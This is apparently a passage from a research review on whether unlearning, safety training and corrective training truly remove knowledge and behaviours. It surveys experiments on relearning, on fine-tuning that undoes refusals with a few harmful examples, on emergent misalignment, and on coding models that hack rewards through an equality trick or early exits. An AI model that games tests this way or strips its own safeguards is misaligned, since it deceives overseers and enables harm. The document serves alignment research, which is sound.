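If the retraining data never activate an input, the weights attached to it don't move, and any edit made there survives. Retraining on the forgotten material activates those inputs again, so the edit is less likely to survive. The number of steps needed to relearn a behavior therefore depends on the retraining data as well as on the weights, and it may be small with one kind of data and very large with another. In the image classifiers that regained forgotten examples without retraining on them, unlearning had presumably changed weights that the retraining examples also used.

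A short relearning time does not imply that the old knowledge can be read out of the network. Probes detected little of it in the models that Kaleem treated with RMU, yet those models relearned more readily than a model that had never been taught. The opposite happened with the lowest-level rules of the artificial grammar, which a probe could read easily but the model relearned slowly. Luo and colleagues' English-only model learned French faster than a random network, though it had no memory of French.

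Fast relearning also doesn't imply that the model was still inclined to show the behavior. Before retraining, Lee and colleagues' bilingual student was no more likely to write Korean than its English-only teacher, and it would have stayed that way without further training. If a corrected coding model returns to the equality trick in 20 steps, it may have kept a habit of looking for ways around the tests, or it may equally have kept only some unusual fluency with Python's equality methods from using the trick thousands of times. We can't tell which from the number of steps alone. Retraining the model on an exploit that doesn't involve equality could help, because a general habit of evading tests should still be useful there and fluency with equality methods should not.

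## Recovery of details that the retraining did not teach

People can disagree about what relearning time counts as fast. A second kind of test avoids this problem by measuring which facts the model recovers rather than how quickly it recovers them. Suppose a model learns a hundred unrelated facts, goes through unlearning on all of them, and is then retrained on fifty. If it can now answer questions about the other fifty, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining data, which contain neither the answers nor any clue to them. The weights must still have held those facts after unlearning.

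This holds however long the retraining takes. A model that never learned the facts could train on the first fifty for a million steps and would still only be guessing about the rest. Write T for the facts in the retraining data, V for the facts in the test, and W for the weights after unlearning. Apart from chance, the retrained model depends only on W and T, so

I(V; retrained model) ≤ I(V; T) + I(V; W | T)

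where I is mutual information, as before. The first term on the right is what the retraining facts reveal about the test facts, which is zero if the two are independent. Anything else the retrained model knows about V comes from the second term, which is what the weights add.

In 1987, Hinton and Plaut retrained a network on 10 of the 100 random pairings it had learned, and it also improved on the other 90. Deeb and Roger turned this effect into a test of unlearning in language models.

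### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger start with independent facts that a model knows, so that knowing all but one gives no practical help with the last. They divide the facts into five parts of 157 questions each, four of which make up T and the fifth V. They run unlearning on all five, retrain the model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. If unlearning has only blocked the model's answers, training that unblocks T should partly unblock V too, because the same unlearning covered both.

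Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. The first set asks for the years of twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 (the other options are 1971, 1973 and 1978). The second comes from MMLU, whose subjects they grouped into categories that share little information. The third comes from WMDP, a benchmark of questions about biology and computer security that could help an attacker. WMDP contains near-duplicates, and retraining on one question of a pair would also teach the other, so they filtered it from 3,260 questions to 785. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, had learned the material in these three sets during pretraining. The fourth set asks for the birth years of people with randomly generated names, which they had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

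They tried gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on sentences stating wrong answers. In the main results, they kept unlearning mild enough that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by at most 5%. To measure the outcome, they defined

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

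The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could help any model.

For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. That is high, but even a model that knew none of the facts would have a recovery rate above zero, because it would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, guessing would give a recovery rate of 25/80, or about 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

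On the historical events, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep dropped to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years. So the need to protect the model's other knowledge does not explain why the milder unlearning failed.

For the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates under 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. (The untaught control was also slightly above 25%, at 31.2% on V, probably in part because Deeb and Roger reported the best of many runs.) Two of the three methods therefore seem to have removed most of what fine-tuning had added, or at least suppressed it in a way this retraining couldn't reverse.

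Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, unlearning experiments such as Kaleem's, which use invented people, may make the methods look better than they would on knowledge from pretraining. Reward hacks learned in RL might in that case also be easier to remove than tendencies from pretraining, because RL comes late in training too.

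The birthday result also shows how sensitive the design is to flaws in the data. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and replace the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and wrong answers. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much.

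A control using a model that had never been taught the facts was possible only for the birthdays, because the other facts were already in Llama 3's pretraining data. For the rest, the claim that T does not teach V depends on careful selection of the facts. The claim seems safe for the years of unrelated events but is less safe for MMLU, where a capable model can sometimes work out an answer from general knowledge that unlearning did not affect.

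### What a failure to recover means

The hidden birthdays described earlier were a harder case for the test. A model that has to forget every birthday it knows can stop giving birthdays altogether, and retraining on any of them would undo that. Deeb and Roger therefore made the model keep some invented birthdays while it forgot others, so that it would have to hide them person by person. The model still answered 82% of the questions about the birthdays it was meant to keep, and retraining on T recovered most of the other hidden ones. Recovery did not take the many attempts that had been needed to hide them.

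A failure to recover is weaker evidence. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might leave V hidden, as Deeb and Roger point out. (Their test did work on one model built to resist fine-tuning, after an extensive search of training settings.)

A network may only partly recover facts that its weights still hold. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies networks that learn some facts, then fine-tune on new ones, and partly regain the old ones as fine-tuning continues. At first, training on the new facts also shifts the network's answers to old questions toward the new answers. Later training reverses this shift, but this correction weakens as the network stops making mistakes on the new facts, so some of the shift remains. Another part of the shift is in the readout, the last layer, which turns internal activations into answers. When the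 researchers froze the readout during fine-tuning, accuracy on the old facts recovered to 61% instead of 56%. The original networks had learned the same facts in both cases, so 56% was less than they could still recover.

### Related topics and related wording

Deeb and Roger retrained on facts of the same kind as the ones they tested. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University retrained on text less closely related to what they tested. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on the Harry Potter books and other material about them, applied unlearning, and then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger".

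An experiment with TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, gave similar results. Retraining on questions about an author's other work brought back the title of a book that the retraining text never mentioned. In both experiments, the missing words returned more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. With TOFU, retraining for more than 40 steps made recovery worse, so a researcher who measured only at the end of a long run could miss the recovery.

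A third experiment used lists of common first names, which Llama 2 memorized exactly. The pair "Anthony Mark" appeared at random places in the lists that the researchers then made the model forget. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. The researchers retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the retraining data never showed "Mark" after "Anthony", and then gave it 100 new lists ending in "Anthony". The table shows how often the pair came back.

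| Retraining | Pair appeared once in the original training | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| After 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| After 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Strongly learned details return sooner and more completely. The zero recovery for a pair that appeared once is harder to interpret, because unlearning may have erased a weak association, or the association may have survived without the retraining reviving it. A reward hack that a model has used thousands of times in RL is presumably more like the pair that appeared seven times.

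The same paper's experiment on dangerous knowledge is less convincing as evidence that unlearned models still store what they were meant to forget. The researchers retrained unlearned models on paragraphs of general information that GPT had written from public articles, and GPT-4's average rating of one model's answers to WMDP questions rose from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10. Although the paragraphs did not contain the answers, general articles about a subject may help any model answer questions about it. The unlearned model's sample answer was also so garbled that part of the rise may have come from the model writing sensible sentences again.

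BLUR, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, concluded that text revives a forgotten item when it is about the same topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two problems with the evidence. BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so some provided more training steps than others. BLUR also scored each model after one pass through the data, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For restoring knowledge of Harry Potter, the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" worked about as well as passages about Harry.

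They then separated topic from wording. Using TOFU, they made a model forget ten authors, and tested it on questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. One retraining set contained all the other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second set contained full-name questions in the same wording, but about authors the model still remembered. To measure how similar two texts are in form, they used

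similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The second set averaged 0.45 against the test questions and the first only 0.23.

Retraining on the questions with similar wording brought back more names after all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, these questions restored names within a few retraining steps. The questions about the right authors restored none even after many steps, even though they could contain the names the model had to produce, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The questions with similar wording named only other people, so the names that returned after training on them must have come from the weights.

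Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words unlearning suppresses. The answers in TOFU follow a template, "The full name of the fictitious author born in … is …", and only the last few words contain the name. They found that the ratio of the model's average loss on the template to its average loss on the name rose throughout unlearning, so the model was mainly losing the template. Retraining on other authors' names restores the template, and the model then completes it with the right name.

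Something similar could happen with the equality trick. Corrective training might mostly lower the probability of the first line, which defines a new class, and affect the lines after it much less. Retraining on honest code that happens to define small classes could then bring back the whole trick.

To fix this, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning. This made the model suppress the template and the name about equally, and when they retrained it on the second set after 50 steps of unlearning, no names came back. But paraphrasing halved the similarity between that set and the questions used for unlearning. The result would be good evidence of removal only if the names also did not come back after retraining on questions in the new wordings.

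T should resemble V in format as well as subject, because retraining on the right topic in the wrong format could fail to revive facts that are still in the weights. Deeb and Roger's design does this well, since both sets use the same kind of multiple-choice question.

### Forgotten images that return without being shown

The image classifiers mentioned earlier regained forgotten examples without retraining on any of them. *From Dormant to Deleted* used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and had a network unlearn 500 of its 5,000 training pictures of airplanes. The researchers then trained it for ten more passes on only the remaining pictures, and it recognized the forgotten airplanes again.

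For the 500 pictures, the researchers chose the most unusual airplanes, which a network can usually label correctly only if it has memorized them. A network will usually recognize a typical airplane even if it has never seen that particular picture, so a correct label doesn't show that it remembers the picture. Even a random sample consists mostly of typical pictures, and a network retrained from scratch without them still labeled nearly all of them correctly. The network retrained from scratch without the unusual pictures labeled slightly under half of them correctly, and further training on the other pictures didn't change that.

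This control serves the same purpose as the 31.2% in the birthday experiment. It shows that the other pictures do not teach the unusual airplanes, so the unlearned networks must have kept something about them. A simple test of the networks' outputs had missed this. When the researchers used the loss to tell whether a picture had been in the training data, they were right 51.6% of the time for a network unlearned with SCRUB and 52.2% for the one retrained from scratch, compared with 50% for random guessing.

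Recovery was somewhat weaker when the retraining used new pictures from the same ten classes. This fits Hinton and Plaut's explanation that items learned together share weights.

The contrast was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. After SCRUB, accuracy on the photographs the network was meant to forget was 86%, and it rose to 93% with further training. For the network retrained from scratch, accuracy fell from 68% to 64%. The contrast is in the same direction as before, but SCRUB had not made the network forget much.

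To find out which unlearning methods are vulnerable, the researchers compared the weights before and after unlearning in two ways. One is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two sets of weights. The other, called linear mode connectivity, mixes the two networks:

θ(m) = (1 − m)·θ_original + m·θ_unlearned

and measures accuracy as m goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the unlearned network is still in the same low-error region as the original. If it collapses in between, a barrier of bad settings separates the two.

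SCRUB and the other vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a little, and SCRUB left no barrier. Methods that resisted recovery better had moved the weights further, and the network retrained from scratch was on the far side of a barrier. Distance was a more reliable predictor of resistance than the presence of a barrier. One method created a large barrier without moving the weights far, and it gave less protection than methods that moved them further. The researchers tested the idea by adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the network on the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes then rose only from 46% to 59% during retraining, but this procedure also lowered accuracy on new pictures.

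Chen and colleagues later found that distance predicts rather poorly how much knowledge language models regain. The results may differ because the two groups tested different sets of unlearning methods. A very small distance may be a useful warning, but measuring distance can't replace retraining the model to see what returns.

### Looking for a forgotten exploit

A researcher might apply this design to reward hacking by teaching a model two exploits, training both away, retraining it on one, and checking whether the other returns. Suppose the coding model once used both the equality trick and a trick that quits the program before the tests run. After correction, the researcher retrains it only on early exits, and the equality trick comes back too. Unlike the recovery of a birthday, this doesn't show that the weights still held the second item, because a model that learns to hack in one way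 may start hacking in other ways that nobody taught it.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. It fine-tuned several models on 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, both GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B found about 35% of the new ones. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The training mostly made the models better at finding exploits they could already find when told to look.

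In a follow-up, EleutherAI reports that GPT-OSS 20B came to use every type of exploit in its test set, although two types stayed below 10%. The test set is supposed to share no exploit types with the training set, but one line of the write-up describes training on "the test split", so this result is less certain. The effect also occurs when models learn to hack through RL. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on various hackable coding tasks and found that the hacking carried over to tasks with a different structure.

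A returning exploit could therefore be a memory or a new discovery. To measure how often the equality trick appears in a model that never learned it, a researcher could train a control model only on early exits, apply the same correction, and then retrain it on early exits. But this control would have less experience of hacking overall, so it may be worse at discovering exploits in general. Teaching it a third exploit in place of the equality trick would make the comparison fairer. The researcher could also choose a model like Qwen, which generalizes less, though EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly in RL.

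A cleaner solution is to test for a detail that a model could not work out through skill at hacking. One of EleutherAI's exploits comes close, since the checker accepts any program with a particular string in a comment. However, a hint in the problem description lets a model deduce the string. Without the hint, a model could know the string only from having learned it.

Suppose a researcher divides coding problems into forty recognizable groups and assigns each group a code word, drawn at random from sixteen invented words. The checker for a group passes any program that contains the group's code word in a comment. RL would be unlikely to find the words without help, so the researcher first shows the model some examples, then uses RL to strengthen the habit. Next, the researcher applies corrective training on all forty groups until the code words no longer appear. The researcher then retrains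 the model on twenty groups and tests it on the other twenty, without rewarding the test answers, because rewards would teach the model the missing words.

The model cannot work out the words for the other twenty groups from the first twenty, so it can only guess, and each guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. It would get five or more of the twenty right by luck only about 0.7% of the time. A control that learned only the first twenty words should score at the guessing rate, and a higher score would mean that the problems or the retraining leak the answers.

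If the model writes the correct words for the untaught groups, then its weights still held them after correction. If it writes code words there but gets them wrong, retraining has spread the habit of using code words to those groups without restoring the correct ones. If it writes no code words there, the researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to the sixteen words. The correct word might be the most likely or, after over-suppression, the least likely. Either pattern across many groups would show that information remains.

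The code words have to be arbitrary so that the model can't guess them. Deeb and Roger restricted their definition of removal to unguessable facts for the same reason. But a company worries more about whether a corrected model still tends to hack than about whether it remembers arbitrary details. The model could lose all forty code words and still look for a way around the next flawed test, or remember every one and never use them. The code-word test can therefore show that correction left part of what RL taught the model in its weights, but it can't measure how strongly the model still tends to hack.

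A less artificial version would use details that vary by chance. Copies of the coding model that find the equality trick in separate RL runs will probably write it slightly differently, perhaps with different class names. A researcher could correct each copy, retrain it on early exits, and check the class names in any equality tricks that reappear. All the copies share the base model's naming tendencies, so a copy that rediscovers the trick from scratch should be no more likely to use its own old class name than another copy's. If copies return to their own old names more often than to each other's, the correction left a trace of the original trick.

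## Reversing safety training with supervised fine-tuning

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, resembles corrective training for reward hacking in that both are meant to change the model's behavior and usually leave its knowledge alone. It is harder to test whether training removed a behavior than whether it removed knowledge, because a few examples can teach the model a behavior as well as reveal that it still has one.

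A researcher can retrain a model on some facts and test it on others, but can't divide up conduct in the same way. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests, and after we fine-tune it on ten answers to such requests, it answers hundreds of others. It may have gone back to an old habit, or it may have learned a new rule of answering every request from the ten examples. The answers to forty independent four-option questions amount to 80 bits, which the model can't learn from other questions, but whether to answer or refuse is a single bit, which it can easily learn from ten examples. I(V; T) in the earlier inequality is therefore no longer close to zero.

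### How quickly refusals disappear

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little fine-tuning it takes to undo refusals. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which had undergone extensive safety training. They collected 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

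| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. None of the harmful examples overlapped with the test instructions. For Llama, training on ten examples took only five gradient steps. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

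Alpaca and Dolly are datasets of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Fine-tuning on either dataset for one pass made both models more harmful, though much less so than fine-tuning on the harmful examples did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against training for harmlessness. Neither explanation requires that a harmful habit survived safety training in suppressed form. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, so the loss of refusals also depends on the training settings.

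These experiments had no comparison model, and it is hard to say what a good one would be. Calculating savings requires a model that never learned to answer harmful requests. But a model that learns to follow instructions learns to answer requests in general, and it may extend this to harmful requests without training on any harmful examples. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that models pretrained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain than others.

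### Capabilities under a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what fine-tuning does inside small networks. In one experiment, they pretrained a transformer to count how often letters such as "a" appear in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" appeared exactly once more than "a". A network can do well on such data by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an intact capability a wrapper.

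When pretraining had included very little practice with "b" and the fine-tuning learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the network's ability to count "a". Jain and colleagues also retrained networks to count "a" again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Networks that had plenty of practice with "b" in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had very little took about 3,000. A comparison network that had first learned to count "b" needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and learned it only at the higher learning rate. If the 3,000 and 4,500 steps refer to the same level of accuracy, even the slower networks relearned in about a third fewer steps than the comparison network.

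A second experiment tested something closer to behavior. Jain and colleagues pretrained language models to write simple children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained these models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a model whose pretraining data had contained no stories with twists. Only one of the three fine-tuning methods had reduced twists to the level of the model that was never taught them, so that method gives the fairest comparison. The table shows the share of stories with a twist at each stage of retraining.

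| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never taught twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both corrected models were ahead of the never-taught model after 30 and 300 steps, but the never-taught model had caught up by step 3,000. All these percentages are rounded multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the corrected models succeeded on nine and seven stories at 30 steps, against five for the never-taught model, and the gap could easily be chance. The training loss is better evidence. In the corrected models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

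This experiment gives much stronger evidence that something survived than the refusal experiments do, because it includes a never-taught model with the same starting rate. The surviving ability was writing a twist, which takes some skill, whereas refusing or answering a request takes hardly any beyond what a chat model already has.

### Safety training compared with unlearning

Safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, while unlearning is supposed to remove it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference shows up under fine-tuning. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on the biology questions in WMDP. Two had gone through unlearning, one with RMU and the other with NPO. The third had gone through safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO),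 which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. The preferred answer to a dangerous question was a refusal.

The researchers then fine-tuned each version on ten examples that did not contain the dangerous knowledge.

| | RMU | NPO | Safety training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
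| Share of the lost accuracy recovered | 92% | 66% | 80% |

The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would score 25%. Safety training held up better than one unlearning method and worse than the other. After fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples, the safety-trained model and both unlearned models recovered fully.

Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers from the models' intermediate layers with the logit lens. This worked worst on the RMU model, where accuracy never rose above 31.8%, and best on the DPO model, where it reached about 50%. Yet the RMU model recovered the most, and Kaleem later found a similar pattern when comparing RMU with NPO.

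The experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would help with something dangerous. Łucki and colleagues counted whichever of the four options had the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused to answer the question in conversation. Their safety training was also unusually close to unlearning, because it used the correct answers as the rejected ones and so directly lowered their probability. This may be why accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Ordinary refusal training might well reduce accuracy less.

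### Drift toward the pretraining distribution

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why safety training should be easy to undo. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, and argue that a small amount of new data disturbs the model's fit to a small dataset much more than its fit to a large one. Approximately,

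(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset) = the same value for every dataset

Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data and the safety data to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, further fine-tuning should damage the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The model would then drift back toward its behavior before safety training, a tendency they call elasticity.

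Their proof assumes that the model is fitted to all the datasets together. In practice, the model is trained on the new data last, and nothing in that training preserves its fit to the older data, so the formula may not hold even roughly. The proof also relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

In one experiment, researchers saved snapshots of several models during supervised fine-tuning. They trained earlier snapshots on answers generated by later ones, and later snapshots on answers generated by earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes very small (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The researchers concluded that models return to an earlier state more easily than they move on from it. But the loss could also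 be lower because the earlier snapshots' answers are easier to predict.

A second experiment is closer to a relearning test. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel version with positive and negative film reviews. Models first trained on more safe answers or positive reviews initially scored better. But their scores dropped faster after a small amount of training on the opposite kind of example, and ended up below those of models that had received less of the first training. Scores then leveled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

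Ji and colleagues see this as a return to the pretrained state, but the models were also learning from the bad examples. A model trained on negative reviews should write negative reviews, whatever it did before. Training the pretrained model directly on the same bad examples would help separate the two explanations. If it leveled off at the same point, the cause would probably be the bad examples and not a return to the pretrained state.

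Even so, the crossing of the curves is surprising, because one might expect more safety training to give more protection. If the result holds up, it is a reason not to judge corrective training by its length or the score it achieves.

### Misaligning a model, repairing it and misaligning it again

Other researchers start with a well-behaved model, make it misaligned and then repair it. Many of them use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. A relearning test also requires repeating the bad training and comparing the model with one that had the same training except for the first round of misalignment.

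Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound advice to repair it, then on risky advice again. In the initial training data, the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 examples of sound advice, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. When Rao and colleagues matched the answer lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again, and much of the repair's apparent speed disappeared. Without this check, they could have mistaken the effect of answer length for evidence that the repair had removed the misalignment and protected against its return.

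Rao and colleagues report no relearning times and did not build a matched control that had never been misaligned. They did train some models in the opposite order, with sound advice first, risky advice second and sound advice last. When these models reach the risky advice, they have already been trained on sound advice but have never been misaligned. With answer lengths matched in both orders, comparing that stage with the last stage of the first order would give a rough estimate of savings.

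Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of misalignment and repair. With each round, the misalignment training tended to leave the model less unsafe than it had in the previous round, and the repair tended to leave it less safe. General ability also declined modestly. If earlier misalignment had made the model easier to misalign, the misalignment training would more likely have left it increasingly unsafe, at least after the first round. But Zhang and colleagues measured safety at the end of each stage, not how quickly it changed, and a model can relearn unsafe behavior quickly and still end up less unsafe than before. They also compared later rounds only with the first. A comparison with a model given as many rounds of harmless fine-tuning would show whether repeated training simply makes the model less responsive.

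Choosing a control for emergent misalignment is difficult because many models barely show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. The control therefore has to start from the same original model as the repaired one, and the researcher has to train several copies of each. Broad misalignment also appeared late, after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. A model could quickly return to giving bad medical advice but take much longer to become broadly misaligned again, so the researcher should time the two separately.

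Misalignment seems to be easy to repair. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of repair data, and misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whatever its source. A repair that works this generally is unlikely to undo the particular changes each source made. Model activations also provide some evidence that repair does not fully remove misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature closely tied to misalignment. In a model made misaligned by training on insecure code, repair with health data reduced this feature but did not return it to its original level.

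### What "Correct, Don't Delete" achieved

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides the most careful comparison of repair data. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Afterward, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. He then continued training for 107 steps on one of three datasets.

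| Repair data | Misaligned answers after repair |
|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |

Even fine-tuning on ordinary chat roughly halved the misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct medical answers nearly eliminated it, whether or not they addressed the questions the model had learned to answer badly. The quality of the model's medical advice did not fully recover, remaining 10 to 13 points below the original model's score of 85.5 out of 100.

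Epifano did not test relearning and leaves open whether the repair removed the misaligned tendency or suppressed it. He cites a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that further harmless training can eliminate misalignment on standard questions while prompts resembling the original bad training data still trigger it. His two medical repairs would suit a relearning test because they left models with almost the same misalignment rate. If one model became misaligned again much sooner than the other, the starting rate could not explain the difference. The control would be the original model, trained on the same chat data and then on the same medical answers, but never on bad advice.

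Epifano's experiment on reward hacking examined an earlier stage, when a model first learns the behavior. He trained the model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. On new tasks that invited hacking, it scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations before training made no difference to the score, but replacing that quarter with honest answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21 points, about half of what the demonstrations had added. The estimate is rough because there were only three runs per condition, with a plausible range of about 8 to 34 points. The result suggests that adding honest examples reduces hacking more than just removing bad ones. But each model was trained only on the edited data, so the experiment didn't test correcting a model that had already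 learned to hack, or retraining one after correction.

### What fast loss of refusals shows

Ten harmful answers can undo a model's refusals, but they can't contain what it needs to respond to hundreds of other instructions across 11 categories. Whatever knowledge it used must already have been in the weights. That knowledge may have been modest, because GPT-4 judged whether the answers broke the rules, not whether they would work. Łucki and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of retained knowledge because their questions had right answers.

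The quick loss of refusals suggests that a model's weights can support both harmful and harmless conduct, and that a small amount of training is enough to switch between them. This reading is more plausible than the idea that the model was inclined to do harm all along and safety training merely covered this up. The repair experiments show that misaligned models can change back quickly too, and by the same logic, their quick recovery from emergent misalignment would mean that they had been good underneath.

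The effect of ordinary helpful data also fits this reading. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly trains a model to answer requests, and its refusals weaken even though the data doesn't teach it to do harm. Refusal may be little more than an exception to a very strong habit of answering. That would make safety training shallow, which matters a great deal to anyone who lets customers fine-tune a model, but it would not show that the model had a hidden wish to cause harm.

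A researcher could separate the two by repeating the experiment with a harmless topic. They could train a model to refuse questions about gardening, using the same method and amount of data as for a category of harmful requests, and then fine-tune it on ordinary helpful answers about other subjects. If both kinds of refusal disappear equally fast, the speed reflects how shallow refusal training is in general, not anything particular to harm. If the refusals of harmful requests disappear much sooner, something specific to those requests is probably speeding up their loss.

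The same control would work for the corrected coding model. The researcher could teach it a harmless habit, such as starting every program with a particular comment, to about the same strength as the equality trick, and then train that habit away with the same corrective method. If a few examples brought back both habits after the same number of steps, the corrective method would explain the equality trick's quick return, which would then not be evidence that cheating is harder to remove than any other habit.

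## Why supervised retraining and renewed reinforcement learning give different speeds

The experiments on safety training all retrained their models on supervised examples. If the equality trick returns to the corrected coding model in practice, RL is the more likely cause, because the company may train the model further on tests with the same flaw. The two kinds of training can give very different relearning times, even when they start from the same weights.

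In supervised fine-tuning, every example shows the model a program that uses the trick, and training makes that program more likely, however unlikely it was before. In RL, the model has to use the trick itself before training can strengthen it. If it does so in only one of 10,000 programs, training can reward the trick only in that one.

### A model with two choices

A toy model illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that a model answers every problem either with the trick, which earns a reward of 1, or with an honest program that fails the tests and earns 0. It uses the trick with probability p, which depends on a single number θ, called the logit:

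p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Supervised training on examples of the trick increases log p. The slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, so with learning rate η,

dθ/dt = η(1 − p).

While p is small, θ rises at an almost constant rate. The time to reach a threshold therefore grows with log(1/p₀), where p₀ is the starting probability.

The simplest form of RL, plain policy gradient, increases the average reward, which here is p itself. The slope of p is p(1 − p), so

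dθ/dt = ηp(1 − p).

This is the supervised rate multiplied by p, because only a share p of the model's samples contain the trick. The time now grows with 1/p₀.

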